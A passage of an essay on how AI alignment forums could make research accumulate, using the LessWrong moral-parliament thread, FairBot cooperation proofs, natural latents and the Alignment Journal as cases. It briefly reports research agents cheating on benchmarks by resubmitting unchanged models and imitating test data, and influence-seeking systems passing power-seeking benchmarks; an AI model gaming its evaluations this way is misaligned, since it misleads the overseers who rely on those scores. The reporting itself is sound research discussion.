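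LessWrong kept the long posts and open comments, and added voting. But much of its early writing, unlike most economists' blog posts, did not comment on an academic literature. There were few papers on AI alignment to link to, no shared data, and no journal to publish an improved version of a good comment, so the site had to fill these roles as well as that of a blog.

In the 1990s, long before he had a blog, Hanson addressed this problem by proposing that scientists bet on disputed claims. People who were right early would profit, and everyone could see the odds. Betting would give people a reason to be careful, but it works only if both sides can agree in advance on what would decide the bet.

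## What happened when alignment forums tried these methods

In 2014, three LessWrong users at an effective altruism summit decided it would be fun to try Polymath's method on the site. One of them posted *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, asking readers to make a loosely described model precise. Conceptual alignment researchers often attempt this kind of task, so the thread is a useful test of Polymath's method, though only a single one.

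### The parliamentary model

Moral uncertainty is the problem of how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is right. Someone might be 60 per cent confident that eating meat is fine and 40 per cent confident that it is as bad as cannibalism. Philosophers call these degrees of confidence credences.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested that such a person imagine a parliament. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, the delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. A small party can get its way on the issues it cares about most by giving up its votes on the others. In Bostrom's example, a person with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in utilitarianism might give part of their income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

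If the delegates used ordinary majority voting, a delegation with 51 per cent of the seats would never need to bargain. Bostrom and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, so that an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Even a large delegation then has a reason to make deals with small ones. The option with the most votes actually always wins, but the delegates don't know this.

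Bostrom acknowledged that this was far from a complete formal model. He wanted to forbid blackmail between delegates but had not fully defined it, and he had not decided who would set the agenda.

The organisers of the LessWrong thread copied two of Polymath's rules, on small comments and on announcing private work. They also asked people to read one another charitably and created a separate place for comments about the experiment itself. They did not set up a wiki or ask anyone to write summaries.

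The organisers asked what properties the parliamentary model should have, how exactly its delegates should negotiate, and whether some formal version of it could be proven better than some other approaches to moral uncertainty. Someone could prove an answer to the third question, but only after the group had agreed on answers to the first two, which the organisers had no way to test.

### One decision at a time

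A user called gjm began with a simple case in which a person faces only one decision, between A and B. According to the first theory, A is vastly worse than B, while according to the second, A is very slightly better. If the person finds the second theory only slightly more probable, its delegates outvote the first theory's and the person chooses A.

The parliament was supposed to protect a theory on the issues that matter most under that theory, but here the losing delegates have nothing to trade. One could exclude such cases, but gjm pointed out that people sometimes do face one last important decision, for example on their deathbed. One could also accept the result, which gjm thought pretty terrible. Gjm preferred to take account of how strongly the delegates feel.

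Someone else suggested that the delegates could negotiate before knowing which decisions will come up. The first theory's delegates could then give way on other possible choices in return for winning this one. Another commenter proposed adding dummy bills that would never take effect, so that the delegates always had something to trade, but admitted that this was ugly.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, gave a further reason for negotiating early. He had proved with Ord and William MacAskill that some similar methods produce circular preferences if people apply them only once they know the choice. The parliament was not quite covered by their proof, but he sketched how the argument would go. Suppose that a person has equal credence in three theories, which rank three options like this:

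| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | A | B | C |
| Theory 2 | B | C | A |
| Theory 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three theories favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. With only two options there is nothing to bargain over, so the person would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. They could then pay a little to swap B for A, pay again to swap A for C, and pay a third time to get back to B.

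This is close to an ideal Polymath comment. It is short and identifies a specific difficulty that anyone can check by counting. It also gave others a reason to prefer one version of the model to another.

### What should the delegates believe?

Another commenter found a problem with the pretend lottery. Suppose four theories, each with 19 per cent credence, all imply that option X would be terrible. According to each, a different one of four other options is best, but the differences among those four hardly matter. A fifth theory, with 24 per cent credence, implies that X is best.

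The delegates of the first four theories think X has a 24 per cent chance whatever they do, so they see no benefit in uniting behind one alternative. They split their votes four ways and X wins. The person then does something they are 76 per cent sure is terrible.

If the delegates knew how the vote really worked, the four parties would unite. But any party with more than half the seats could then ignore the others, which the pretend lottery was meant to prevent. The commenter called this a dilemma about the delegates' information.

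One person replied that the problem disappears if each vote is between only two options, or if delegates can approve as many options as they like. Approval voting works in this example, because all four parties could approve all four alternatives, which would each get 76 per cent. Another person suggested eliminating options one at a time and having delegates forget each earlier round. The lottery was meant to give delegates a reason to compromise, and neither person worked out whether they would still have enough reason to do so under the new rules.

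Other comments were about how clever the delegates should be. Yudkowsky pointed out that they must not negotiate quite like real agents, since a real agent might threaten to do something terrible unless the others gave in. He also asked whether some form of negotiation was equivalent to the right answer, or whether the parliament was just an awkward tool for getting closer to it.

One commenter reported on two workshops in Boston that had discussed a related problem in AI design. If an AI makes decisions through a parliament of value systems and is about to build a more powerful successor, a majority could vote for a successor that represents only the majority. Participants had tried several voting systems and found none that reliably prevented this. Someone replied that delegates might all promise in advance never to support such a proposal, but that a party might refuse if it expected to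 get the first chance to exclude its rivals.

The user ESRogs tried to get the group to agree on a simple version of the model, with 100 delegates, ten bills, and a known score for how much each delegate wanted each bill to pass. ESRogs asked for objections before moving on to negotiating strategies, as the Polymath rules recommend. The first replies were helpful. One recommended starting with two delegates and two bills, and another noticed that voting on the bills in a fixed order would make some promises hard to enforce. But the discussion then turned to whether bills should have separate scores at all. For example, a delegate who opposes eating people but not cows would change their mind about a ban on eating people if an earlier bill declared that cows were people. The point is fair, but by then the group was debating the model's set-up instead of analysing it.

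### Bargaining instead of voting

The most productive part of the thread began when a commenter suggested replacing the votes with bargaining theory, a branch of economics. Its standard method, the Nash bargaining solution, starts from the disagreement point, which is what each side would get if they failed to agree. The solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over that point.

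Using the product avoids having to compare a unit of wrongness on one moral theory with a unit on another, which nobody knows how to do. Doubling all the numbers for one theory doubles every product, so the same outcome still comes first.

The commenter did not know what to use as the disagreement point. Someone replied that a natural choice was the lottery that would occur if the delegates made no deals.

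Cotton-Barratt then worked through a small example to find out whether bargaining differs from a simpler method. In the simpler method, one puts the theories' values on a common scale, weights them by credence and adds them up. In his example, a person has a 50 per cent chance of facing a choice between A and B, and otherwise will face a choice between C and D. The values are:

| | A | B | C | D |
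|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Theory 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The theories are mirror images, so any method that uses only their structure must put them on the same scale. If the person has credence 2/3 in Theory 1, adding up the credence-weighted values clearly favours A over B, but C and D tie because 2/3 × 1 equals 1/3 × 2.

Without a deal, Theory 1's delegates get their way two-thirds of the time, and the expected value is 1 on Theory 1 and 1/2 on Theory 2. Both sides can do better by always choosing A, which matters more on Theory 1, and choosing C with some lower probability *y*. The expected values are then 1 + *y*/2 and 1 − *y*, so the gains are *y*/2 and 1/2 − *y*. Their product is largest when *y* is 1/4. The bargainers therefore choose D three-quarters of the time, even though C and D are equally good under the other method, which adds up values.

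Cotton-Barratt had assumed without proof that the best deal always includes A, and asked for someone to check. He was right. Theory 1 loses twice what Theory 2 gains when the delegates give up some of the chance of A, but only half what Theory 2 gains when they give up some of the chance of C, so they should start with C.

The example also gave both sides equal bargaining power. One participant at first defended this, arguing that the disagreement point already reflected the credences, but later posted a correction. A theory with twice the credence has twice as many delegates, and multiplying all the delegates' gains is the same as raising each theory's gain to a power proportional to its credence. With these weights *y* becomes 1/3 instead of 1/4, so the delegates still favour D and the conclusion still holds.

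Not every mistake was caught so neatly. In the same exchange, a commenter compared equal and weighted bargaining for two theories with credences of 90 and 10 per cent. The possible outcomes were all pairs of positive values (*x*, *y*) with *x*² + *y*² at most 1. The commenter reported that equal bargaining from the no-deal lottery gives about (0.95, 0.28), and bargaining from zero with nine delegates against one gives (0.98, 0.16). On these figures, equal bargaining is better for the less probable theory.

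The second figure is wrong. The largest value of *x*⁹*y* occurs when *x*² is 0.9 and *y*² is 0.1, which gives about (0.95, 0.32). In this example the less probable theory does slightly better with the weighted delegates, the opposite of what the commenter concluded. The next reply accepted weighted delegates for a different reason and didn't correct the figure. Anyone who knew a little calculus could have found the mistake in a few minutes, but no one was responsible for checking.

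### What became of the thread

The discussion ended without a summary. To learn what the participants established, a reader has to read the whole thread, work out which replies superseded earlier comments, and redo the calculations.

In September 2019 someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, whether any thorough discussion of moral parliaments existed. They had already found the LessWrong thread, Bostrom's original blog post and a set of slides, and were surprised not to find a paper. The person who answered told them to look out for one that Cotton-Barratt was writing with the philosopher Hilary Greaves.

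A draft of that paper had appeared the month before. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) use the Nash solution with each theory's gain raised to the power of its credence, as the thread had ended up doing. They consider the no-deal lottery as one possible disagreement point. They do not cite the thread, and they write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet explored using bargaining theory for moral uncertainty.

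A note in the draft credits Cotton-Barratt with the idea of trying the Nash solution, but a reader of the paper would not learn of the LessWrong thread where another user raised it. He may well have had the idea before that user raised it, and the note may only be meant to divide the credit between the two co-authors. Academics also have no settled custom for citing pseudonymous comments.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt went well beyond the thread. They proved, for example, that if there are only two options and each theory's worst outcome is the disagreement point, the solution is a lottery weighted by credence, regardless of how strongly each theory favours its option. This generalises gjm's problem about a single decision.

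They also examined what happens when the delegates consider several decisions together. Jenny, in their example, has equal credence in utilitarianism and in common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give money either to prevent human extinction or to help homeless people. The values of each combination, first on utilitarianism and then on common sense, are:

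| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Under the Nash solution, Jenny should toss a fair coin for each decision if she treats them separately, for a total expected value of 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one decision, she should let two people die and give the money to preventing extinction, which is worth 9 on both. Considering everything at once would therefore help, but nobody can list every decision they will ever face. The thread's suggestion that delegates negotiate in advance has the same problem.

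Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also objected that many people who are torn between two charities want to split their money between them. The Nash solution allows this, but treats tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to one charity as equally good. In the draft, they tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of adding up. By the time a journal published the article in 2023, they considered this an open question.

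*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the first formal presentation of the parliament and describes the same cycle among A, B and C as a major theoretical problem. It cites Bostrom's 2009 blog post and the paper on bargaining, but not the thread. Ord did not need the thread to know about the cycle, since he had co-authored the work that Cotton-Barratt drew on.

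The thread would have been more useful to Newberry and Ord on the question of what delegates should believe. They recommend the pretend lottery, in which the option with the most votes actually wins, partly to avoid choosing an option that almost everyone rejects. But the example of the four divided parties shows that this can still happen. Newberry and Ord do not discuss this problem, although a commenter had described it seven years earlier.

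They also left the negotiation informal. Their main example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, and is unsure how much animals matter. They think her delegates would most plausibly settle on the curry, since none of them strongly objects to it. That seems right, but they reached that conclusion by judgement, not calculation. The thread's second question, how exactly the delegates should negotiate, was still open.

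Later writers cited the papers. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) develops another version of the bargaining approach and states that only Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had discussed the approach so far. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter complained that the draft ignored what they considered a central open problem for moral parliaments, which arises when delegates bargain before they know how large the universe is. Utilitarian delegates might give up their influence in small universes in exchange for more in large ones, where they could do much more good. If our universe then turns out to be one of the smaller possibilities, the person whose moral views the delegates represent seems bound to live selfishly.

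By the three tests, the thread did fairly well on being found, unevenly on whether its results hold, and badly on reuse. Some of its ideas reached the academic literature, but probably because Cotton-Barratt remembered them. Anyone who had not taken part, such as Plant, had little reason to look at the thread. A one-page summary of the cycle, the problem of the divided parties and the corrected calculation might have changed that, and would have taken very little work.

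### Problems with exact statements

Other users of the same forums have worked on precisely defined problems. The most successful example began with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. One strategy is for a program to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then even the slightest difference in the code would prevent cooperation.

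In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev described a more flexible approach on LessWrong, in which the programs look for proofs about each other. One such program, later named FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It isn't obvious what two FairBots would do, since each one's choice seems to depend on the other's.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two FairBots will cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways. The theorem says that if any standard system of arithmetic can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. Let *S* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *S* is provable, each program will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and *S* will be true. The system can prove this about the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove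 *S*, and both programs cooperate.

Six researchers, including Christiano and Yudkowsky, developed the idea at a MIRI workshop and in a 2014 paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. One weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could safely defect. Before cooperating, the paper's PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with FairBot and itself.

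Readers could check the proofs, and the researchers wrote software that calculates what any two programs of this type will do. Others then built on the result. FairBot may have to search forever, which no real program can do, so Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited time. He could start from the earlier result without deciding whether he agreed with the researchers about AI. The proofs do not show whether we can learn much about real AI systems from such programs.

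Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher, posted "Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory", in which he asked whether there is a topological space *X* with a continuous map from *X* onto the space of all continuous functions from *X* to the numbers between 0 and 1. The points of *X* can represent agents, each with some probability of cooperating with every other agent. Garrabrant wanted a collection in which every continuous pattern of behaviour belongs to at least one agent.

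If agents could only cooperate or defect, with no probabilities and no requirement of continuity, this would be impossible. For example, an agent whose behaviour was "do to each agent the opposite of what that agent does to itself" would have to do to itself the opposite of what it does to itself. Probabilities remove the contradiction, because the opposite of cooperating half the time is also cooperating half the time. Every continuous function from the numbers between 0 and 1 to themselves leaves at least one number unchanged, so no argument of this type can rule out such a space.

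People can work on this problem without having read anything else by Garrabrant. Partial answers are also useful, because once someone proves that no space of a certain kind works, others can stop looking there. But the problem has no measure of progress like the bound on prime gaps, so it is hard to know whether a solution is close.

In April 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for the answer to a question about "natural latents", which they hope to use to explain when two minds that learn from different data will arrive at the same concepts. For example, suppose somebody picks one of two biased coins, one that lands heads a third of the time and one that lands heads two-thirds of the time, and tosses it in two long batches. The choice of coin is a natural latent for the two batches because either batch alone is enough to identify the coin almost certainly, and once the coin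 is known, the results of one batch don't help predict the results of the other.

The definition also permits latents that contain irrelevant randomness. If a latent combined the choice of coin with the roll of an unrelated die, both conditions would still hold in a weaker form, in which a second batch of tosses adds almost nothing to what the first reveals about the latent, even though nobody could work out the die roll from the tosses. In this case one can just discard the die. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know whether one can always find a latent that either batch of data nearly determines, while increasing the errors in the conditions by at most a fixed factor.

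In August they posted their own argument that the answer is yes, along with a proof of a related result about replacing a latent with a random guess based on the data. About two months later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed them that this second result was wrong. Lorell then published a version that holds for a different measure of error, and opened it by telling readers about the mistake.

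Because the result was stated exactly, Gillen and Harwood could show that the proof failed, and Wentworth and Lorell had to accept it. Arguments about an essay like Christiano's are rarely settled this way. An exact statement makes refutation possible, but someone still has to check it. The faulty calculation in the parliamentary thread was just as easy to refute, and it survived because no one who cared about the answer went back to it. Wentworth and Lorell were still relying on their result, which gave other people a reason to examine it.

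### Two plans modelled on question sites

When MIRI was planning the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, several people mentioned MathOverflow as a model. A member of the team agreed that it was very relevant but said the new forum's purpose would differ in several ways. One user recommended a talk by Joel Spolsky, a founder of Stack Exchange, on how a forum's design affects its users' behavior. The user also suggested consulting David Zureick-Brown, a founder of MathOverflow who was already interested in MIRI's work.

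MIRI opened a forum for posts and comments instead of a question site. This was probably sensible for a group whose members were still looking for the right definitions, since MathOverflow's moderators close questions that are too open-ended. But a small question about a definition or a proof had no page of its own where later readers could find it.

In 2025 a doctoral student in Cambridge who worked on AI safety proposed a site of that kind on the Stack Exchange network. AI safety organisations mostly answered technical questions in private conversations or on their own Slack channels, so people in different organisations asked the same questions and could not see one another's answers. LessWrong already let users post questions, but the student often had questions that seemed too short and technical for it.

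Most of the 20 or so people the student had consulted liked the idea, and Geodesic Research, a new research organisation, agreed to support it through its first trial. The main worry was whether the field was large enough. To pass the first of four stages, a proposal needs 60 followers and 40 sample questions with at least ten votes each. Because each user can cast only five of these votes, that takes at least 80 people. The student expected it to be harder to meet a later requirement of about 150 users who had each earned 200 points of reputation, which would mean recruiting a significant part of the field.

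The student was still 85 per cent confident that the site would become a widely valued resource within two years if someone competent spent four weeks organising it. But the student preferred to do research and was looking for somebody else to take over. Polymath's hosts also had to put aside their own work, but in return they got to help prove a theorem.

The proposal was meant for questions that suit a question-and-answer site and left larger conceptual disputes to LessWrong, but its timing was unfortunate. To help people think of sample questions, the student suggested they look at the last thing they had asked a search engine or a language model. Those were the right questions to collect, but people may already have gotten answers from those tools.

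## Which features could alignment forums adopt?

When alignment researchers have borrowed from the mathematicians, they have usually taken only part of the method. The organisers of the 2014 thread copied Polymath's rules for commenting but not its summaries, and the student who proposed a Stack Exchange site hoped somebody else would run it. The case for borrowing more depends on three premises:

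1. Features such as hosts, summaries and checkable claims caused results to accumulate in mathematics.
2. Alignment forums lack those features.
3. The features would also work on questions about alignment.

If all three are true, forums that adopted the features would accumulate more results. But they shouldn't necessarily adopt every one, because a feature's drawbacks can outweigh its benefits.

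### Did the features cause accumulation?

The stalled Polymath projects are a reason for doubt. Polymath5, for example, stalled despite having a precise problem and an energetic host. Perhaps Polymath8 was both well organised and successful because its promising problem attracted very capable people.

That is a serious objection to the claim that the features are enough to solve a hard problem, but less is needed for researchers to build on earlier work. Tao used a reduction from Polymath5, and the Equational Theories Project left notes for whoever took up its last open question. We can see how the record helped in both cases, which is better evidence than a count of successful projects.

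The closest thing to an experiment was done on AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had five agents work in parallel on one fault in a small language model. Before they began, four other agents wrote a survey of earlier research. After each attempt, an agent posted its result and code to a shared forum, where the other four working on the fault could read and extend them.

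Removing the forum lowered the agents' score for reducing sycophancy (a model's habit of giving in to users who are wrong) from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Removing the survey lowered it from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, while cutting off the internet made no detectable difference. Each figure comes from a single run, and the intact system's score differed between the first two comparisons, 23.3 against 29.4 per cent, by about as much as the forum's apparent effect. The experiment therefore supports the premise only slightly, and people may not behave like these agents.

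### Do the forums lack them?

LessWrong already has wiki pages, lets users post questions, and shows which later posts link to an essay. But someone has to maintain the content. For example, the wiki's page about intellectual progress on LessWrong is a stub that nobody has edited since February 2025.

One could also object that the forums do not need closer review because open discussion already works better. Wei Dai, an independent researcher and longtime LessWrong contributor, argued this in *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review* (2017). Some people had told him that without peer review, academics would be overwhelmed by the work of cranks and by ideas that had already been refuted. Dai answered that on LessWrong he could judge work in his own specialty directly and rely on votes and comments for the rest. Every specialist on a forum can see all unfiltered work in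 the field, and only one of them has to notice promising work and point it out. People also think before they comment because everyone can see what they write.

An academic replied that filtering out cranks took so much effort that academics had given up, and that they too had stopped doing it on LessWrong. Dai suggested that a busy academic could look only at posts with many votes or praise from people they trusted. This would save time, but it weakens his argument, because an overlooked post needs a specialist who reads posts that nobody has upvoted yet. Another commenter had published an article that two anonymous reviewers greatly improved. Each reviewer had to search for flaws and write a couple of pages, and the commenter thought the reviewers might have ignored the same article online.

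Two years later, in *Forum participation as a research strategy*, Dai wrote that his best ideas had come from taking part in online discussions. Commenting took him little willpower, showed him what he did not know, and led him to combine ideas from different threads. He distinguished this from the claim that posts are a good way for a research community to communicate. A reader pointed out that a long discussion may bring two researchers to agree but leave a transcript of little use to anyone else.

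Forums may therefore be better than journals at producing ideas but worse at storing them, and accumulating knowledge depends on storing it. Forums mainly lack labour, since nobody is required to read a post closely or record where a discussion ended.

### Would they work on alignment questions?

Many alignment researchers could accept everything so far and still expect the features to fail. Mathematicians usually begin with a question that others agree is worth answering. On this view, the hard part of conceptual alignment work is finding the right question, and people who make a vague question precise too early may spend years on the wrong one. For example, if the participants in the 2014 thread had ignored the objections to ESRogs's simple model, they might have proved theorems about a parliament that nobody wanted.

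A measure of progress makes this danger worse, because it rewards everyone for going the same way. Alignment researchers have particular reason to worry, since much of their field studies what happens when a system pursues a measure instead of the goal behind it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues, describes how AI research could, even without sabotage, produce compelling results with a critical error that neither people nor other AI agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned their next system. A failure they knew about would be less dangerous, because they could hold the system back.

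Other people think that vagueness hides errors, because defenders of a vague claim can adjust its meaning whenever someone objects. An exact claim, such as Wentworth and Lorell's faulty result on natural latents, can't be adjusted this way. Exact definitions are also easier to criticize, since readers can look for counterexamples.

Abram Demski's work on decision theory is a good example. One can compare theories of how an agent should decide by testing them on a range of problems, but some problems are unfair because they penalise an agent for something other than its decisions. Demski proposed exact conditions for a fair problem. In a short public review, which the founders of the Alignment Journal later reprinted as a model, Daniel Herrmann wrote that agreement on such a definition might help the field, because many ways of evaluating decision theories presuppose the issues in dispute.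 Because the definition was exact, he could also identify a bias in it. It treats two copies of an agent that see different things in the same way as one agent that might have seen either, which suits the theory Demski was studying better than some of its rivals.

#### What precise measures achieved

The main results of Chen and colleagues show how much precise measures can do for alignment, at least where researchers have them. They chose ten failures, including sycophancy, hallucination and deception, which here means that a model under pressure states something it privately knows to be false. For each failure they had three to five benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a scoring rule. They calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a new training method closed:

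share closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If a perfect score is 1, a model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap. The researchers combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which for two values is the square root of their product. A method that closes 0.64 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.04 on another gets √(0.64 × 0.04), or 0.16, although the ordinary average is 0.34. If a method closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, it gets zero overall, so an agent could not win by excelling on one easy test.

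The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They hid another benchmark from the agents, and for all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark too. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In an early trial on a far more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65 per cent on a combined audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

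Twenty-eight human researchers, with up to eight hours for each idea, proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy results. But giving agents a human idea to start from did not help either, so they apparently did not need expert guidance on what to try once the measures existed.

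A smaller finding is more relevant to the dispute about precision. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, their gains did not generalise, as critics of early precision would expect, but optimising several different measures produced methods that also passed the hidden test.

Like the participants in Polymath8, the agents mostly refined known methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In two extra runs, the researchers accepted a method only if an AI judge considered it novel enough, and the benchmark scores were at least as good as before. In separate audits, where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. A group that can measure its progress can therefore require some novelty, but it will not always benefit.

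Agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and in ten cases they wrote training data that imitated a benchmark. Anyone running a forum with a leaderboard should expect people to try both.

All this applies to failures that somebody already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark, and that some dangers may first appear in more capable systems. The influence-seeking systems in Christiano's essay would be among the hardest cases, because they could also do well on the benchmarks for power seeking, one of the ten failures.

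#### When experts have to judge

Without a measure, researchers have to use their judgement about which questions are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how far experienced people share that judgement. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 AI-written experiment proposals on a scale of 1 to 5, with four people reading each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often a person's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers outside their discussion pair.

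Before the discussions, people agreed 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49 per cent of the time overall. Agreement rose only for judgements that someone held with strong confidence, from 59 to 68 per cent. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimated that other experts would match these labels 77 per cent of the time, but these were unusually clear cases. Agreement also does not show that a proposal is good, since experts can agree on a bad one. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60 per cent of the time.

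When the team presented *TASTE* on LessWrong, one reader worked out that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, which is too short for a considered opinion. Another objected that the researchers had talked to one another while the models judged alone. The team accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

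The low agreement seems to support the view that finding the right question is the hard part. If experts hardly agree on which of two proposals is better, a forum cannot rely on their votes to choose its problems. But transcripts of the discussions show that one person had misread the proposal in 17 per cent of cases, both found it confusing in 6 per cent, and one did not know about relevant earlier work in 9 per cent. Clearer writing and a good summary could have prevented many of these disagreements, which make up nearly a third of the total.

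Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment might settle some of those. In 21 per cent, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and ease differently, and greater precision would not have made them agree. For conceptual work, an experiment could probably settle a smaller share.

The worry about settling on the wrong question applies much more to measures of progress than to precise claims, because a leaderboard gets everyone working toward the same goal. Someone who makes a precise claim commits nobody else to it, and if it answers the wrong question, others can read why and move on. Forums could ask for precise claims almost everywhere and use measures only for failures that researchers can test in several independent ways.

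### The Alignment Journal

The founders of the Alignment Journal, which began in 2026, agree with Dai that forums are fast. But they consider forum feedback extremely uneven, since most work never gets a deep reading by an expert unless it is very popular. Their journal supplements open discussion. Authors normally have to post a paper on a public preprint server before submitting it, so people can debate it online in the meantime.

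The journal pays reviewers to read closely. As a starting point, the founders proposed paying a reviewer $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, another $100 for each week the review arrived ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary of the review. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered in two weeks with a summary, would earn 2 × $500 + $200 + $300, or $1,500. The founders thought it reasonable to spend about $3,000 on reviewers per paper, given that a typical American research paper costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce.

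The Unjournal already pays its evaluators, but Dai suggested in 2017 that online discussion works well partly because no money is at stake. The journal's founders share some of this concern. They think people may dispute what counts as an excellent review and editors might favour their friends, so they are prepared to change or drop the payments. Under their plan, reviewers stay anonymous during the review, which protects junior people who criticise senior ones. When the editors accept a paper, they publish the reviewers' names by default.

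The founders first called the public summary a "reviewer abstract" and now call it a review summary. In it, a reviewer explains what the paper contributes, where it is weak, how it relates to earlier work and who would benefit from reading it. Herrmann wrote one about Demski's paper for the proceedings of a 2025 conference, where reviewers could earn $100 for a summary on top of their review fee. The organisers had feared conflict with authors, but there was very little. Long threads on the alignment forums need similar summaries, but few have them.

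The Alignment Journal's editors want papers whose main claim would still matter if one deleted any particular model, dataset or benchmark. That claim can be a theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". They also ask for negative results, including refutations of published work and failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain why they failed. Such papers would give newcomers the record of failures that Soares thought they might need.

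The journal's scope excludes much of what people post on the forums. The editors normally decline, without review, papers that just introduce a benchmark or report what someone found inside a model, as well as research agendas without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. For now they are also unlikely to consider work on governance or on how AI affects society. Chen and colleagues' study might well fall outside the scope because it judges training methods mainly by their scores. *What failure looks like* might too, even though Christiano advises the journal, because it is hard to say what would show the essay wrong. When a reader asked about very speculative philosophy, a team member replied that even a slight perception of softness could hurt a new journal.

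MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that submissions were open. At that point the journal's home page listed four manuscripts under review and no published papers, and the editors had found three of the nine reviewers they needed. As of December 2026, it is too early to judge the journal by its results.

Two of the manuscripts do show how research could build on earlier work. *General Agents Contain World Models* starts from a theorem about agents that do almost as well as possible on a wide range of tasks. Such an agent must know enough about its surroundings that someone could approximately reconstruct them by querying it. The original proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can observe everything relevant, but the new proof needs neither assumption.

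*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* examines the old worry that pursuing an imperfect measure of human values too hard will end in catastrophe, which is close to the first half of Christiano's essay. It uses a mathematical model to identify conditions under which this would happen. People who doubt the worry can say which condition they expect real systems not to meet.

### What each feature would cost

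Maintained summaries are the best place to start. They suit almost any subject, because a summary can state where people disagree without deciding who is right. At the 2025 conference, $100 was enough to get one written, though the reviewers had already read the paper closely. An AI model could draft a summary of a long thread, but a participant would have to check it, especially for missing objections. To get people to do this work, a forum might have to pay them or display the summary above the thread with the writer's name. Someone also has to update the summary, or it will become outdated, as the Alignment Forum's reading list for beginners has.

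A public list of open problems takes more work, because somebody has to keep it accurate for years. The UK AI Security Institute already publishes a set of alignment problems, summarizing each and explaining why it matters. A list for the forums should also give each problem a status, such as open, solved or abandoned, and link to the work that justifies it. Garrabrant's question about agents would fit easily. Christiano's question about influence-seeking is too broad for the list, which could instead include narrower claims that people's answers depend on.

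Hosts are the hardest feature to provide, because the people who know enough to host an alignment problem usually have research programmes of their own. A forum could probably support only a few hosted problems at a time. It should prefer problems that split into parts, or problems where somebody has just made a breakthrough that others can improve, as Zhang had. It could also limit each host's commitment to a couple of months and pay them for their time. Even a host who did only a little would have been useful in the parliamentary thread.

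Formal checking used to take a lot of work too, but it takes much less now that AI models can write long Lean proofs. It suits only the small part of alignment research that consists of theorems.

Ordinary AI reviews have a wider scope. The founders of the Alignment Journal describe a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, whose organisers obtained an AI review of each of 22,977 submissions for less than $1 apiece. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine qualities, and the advantage in finding technical errors was among the largest. The AI reviewers were weaker at judging whether work was new or important, and they dwelt on small points. They would probably have caught the wrong figure in the parliamentary thread, but would not have been reliable judges of whether the parliament was worth studying.

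### An illustration

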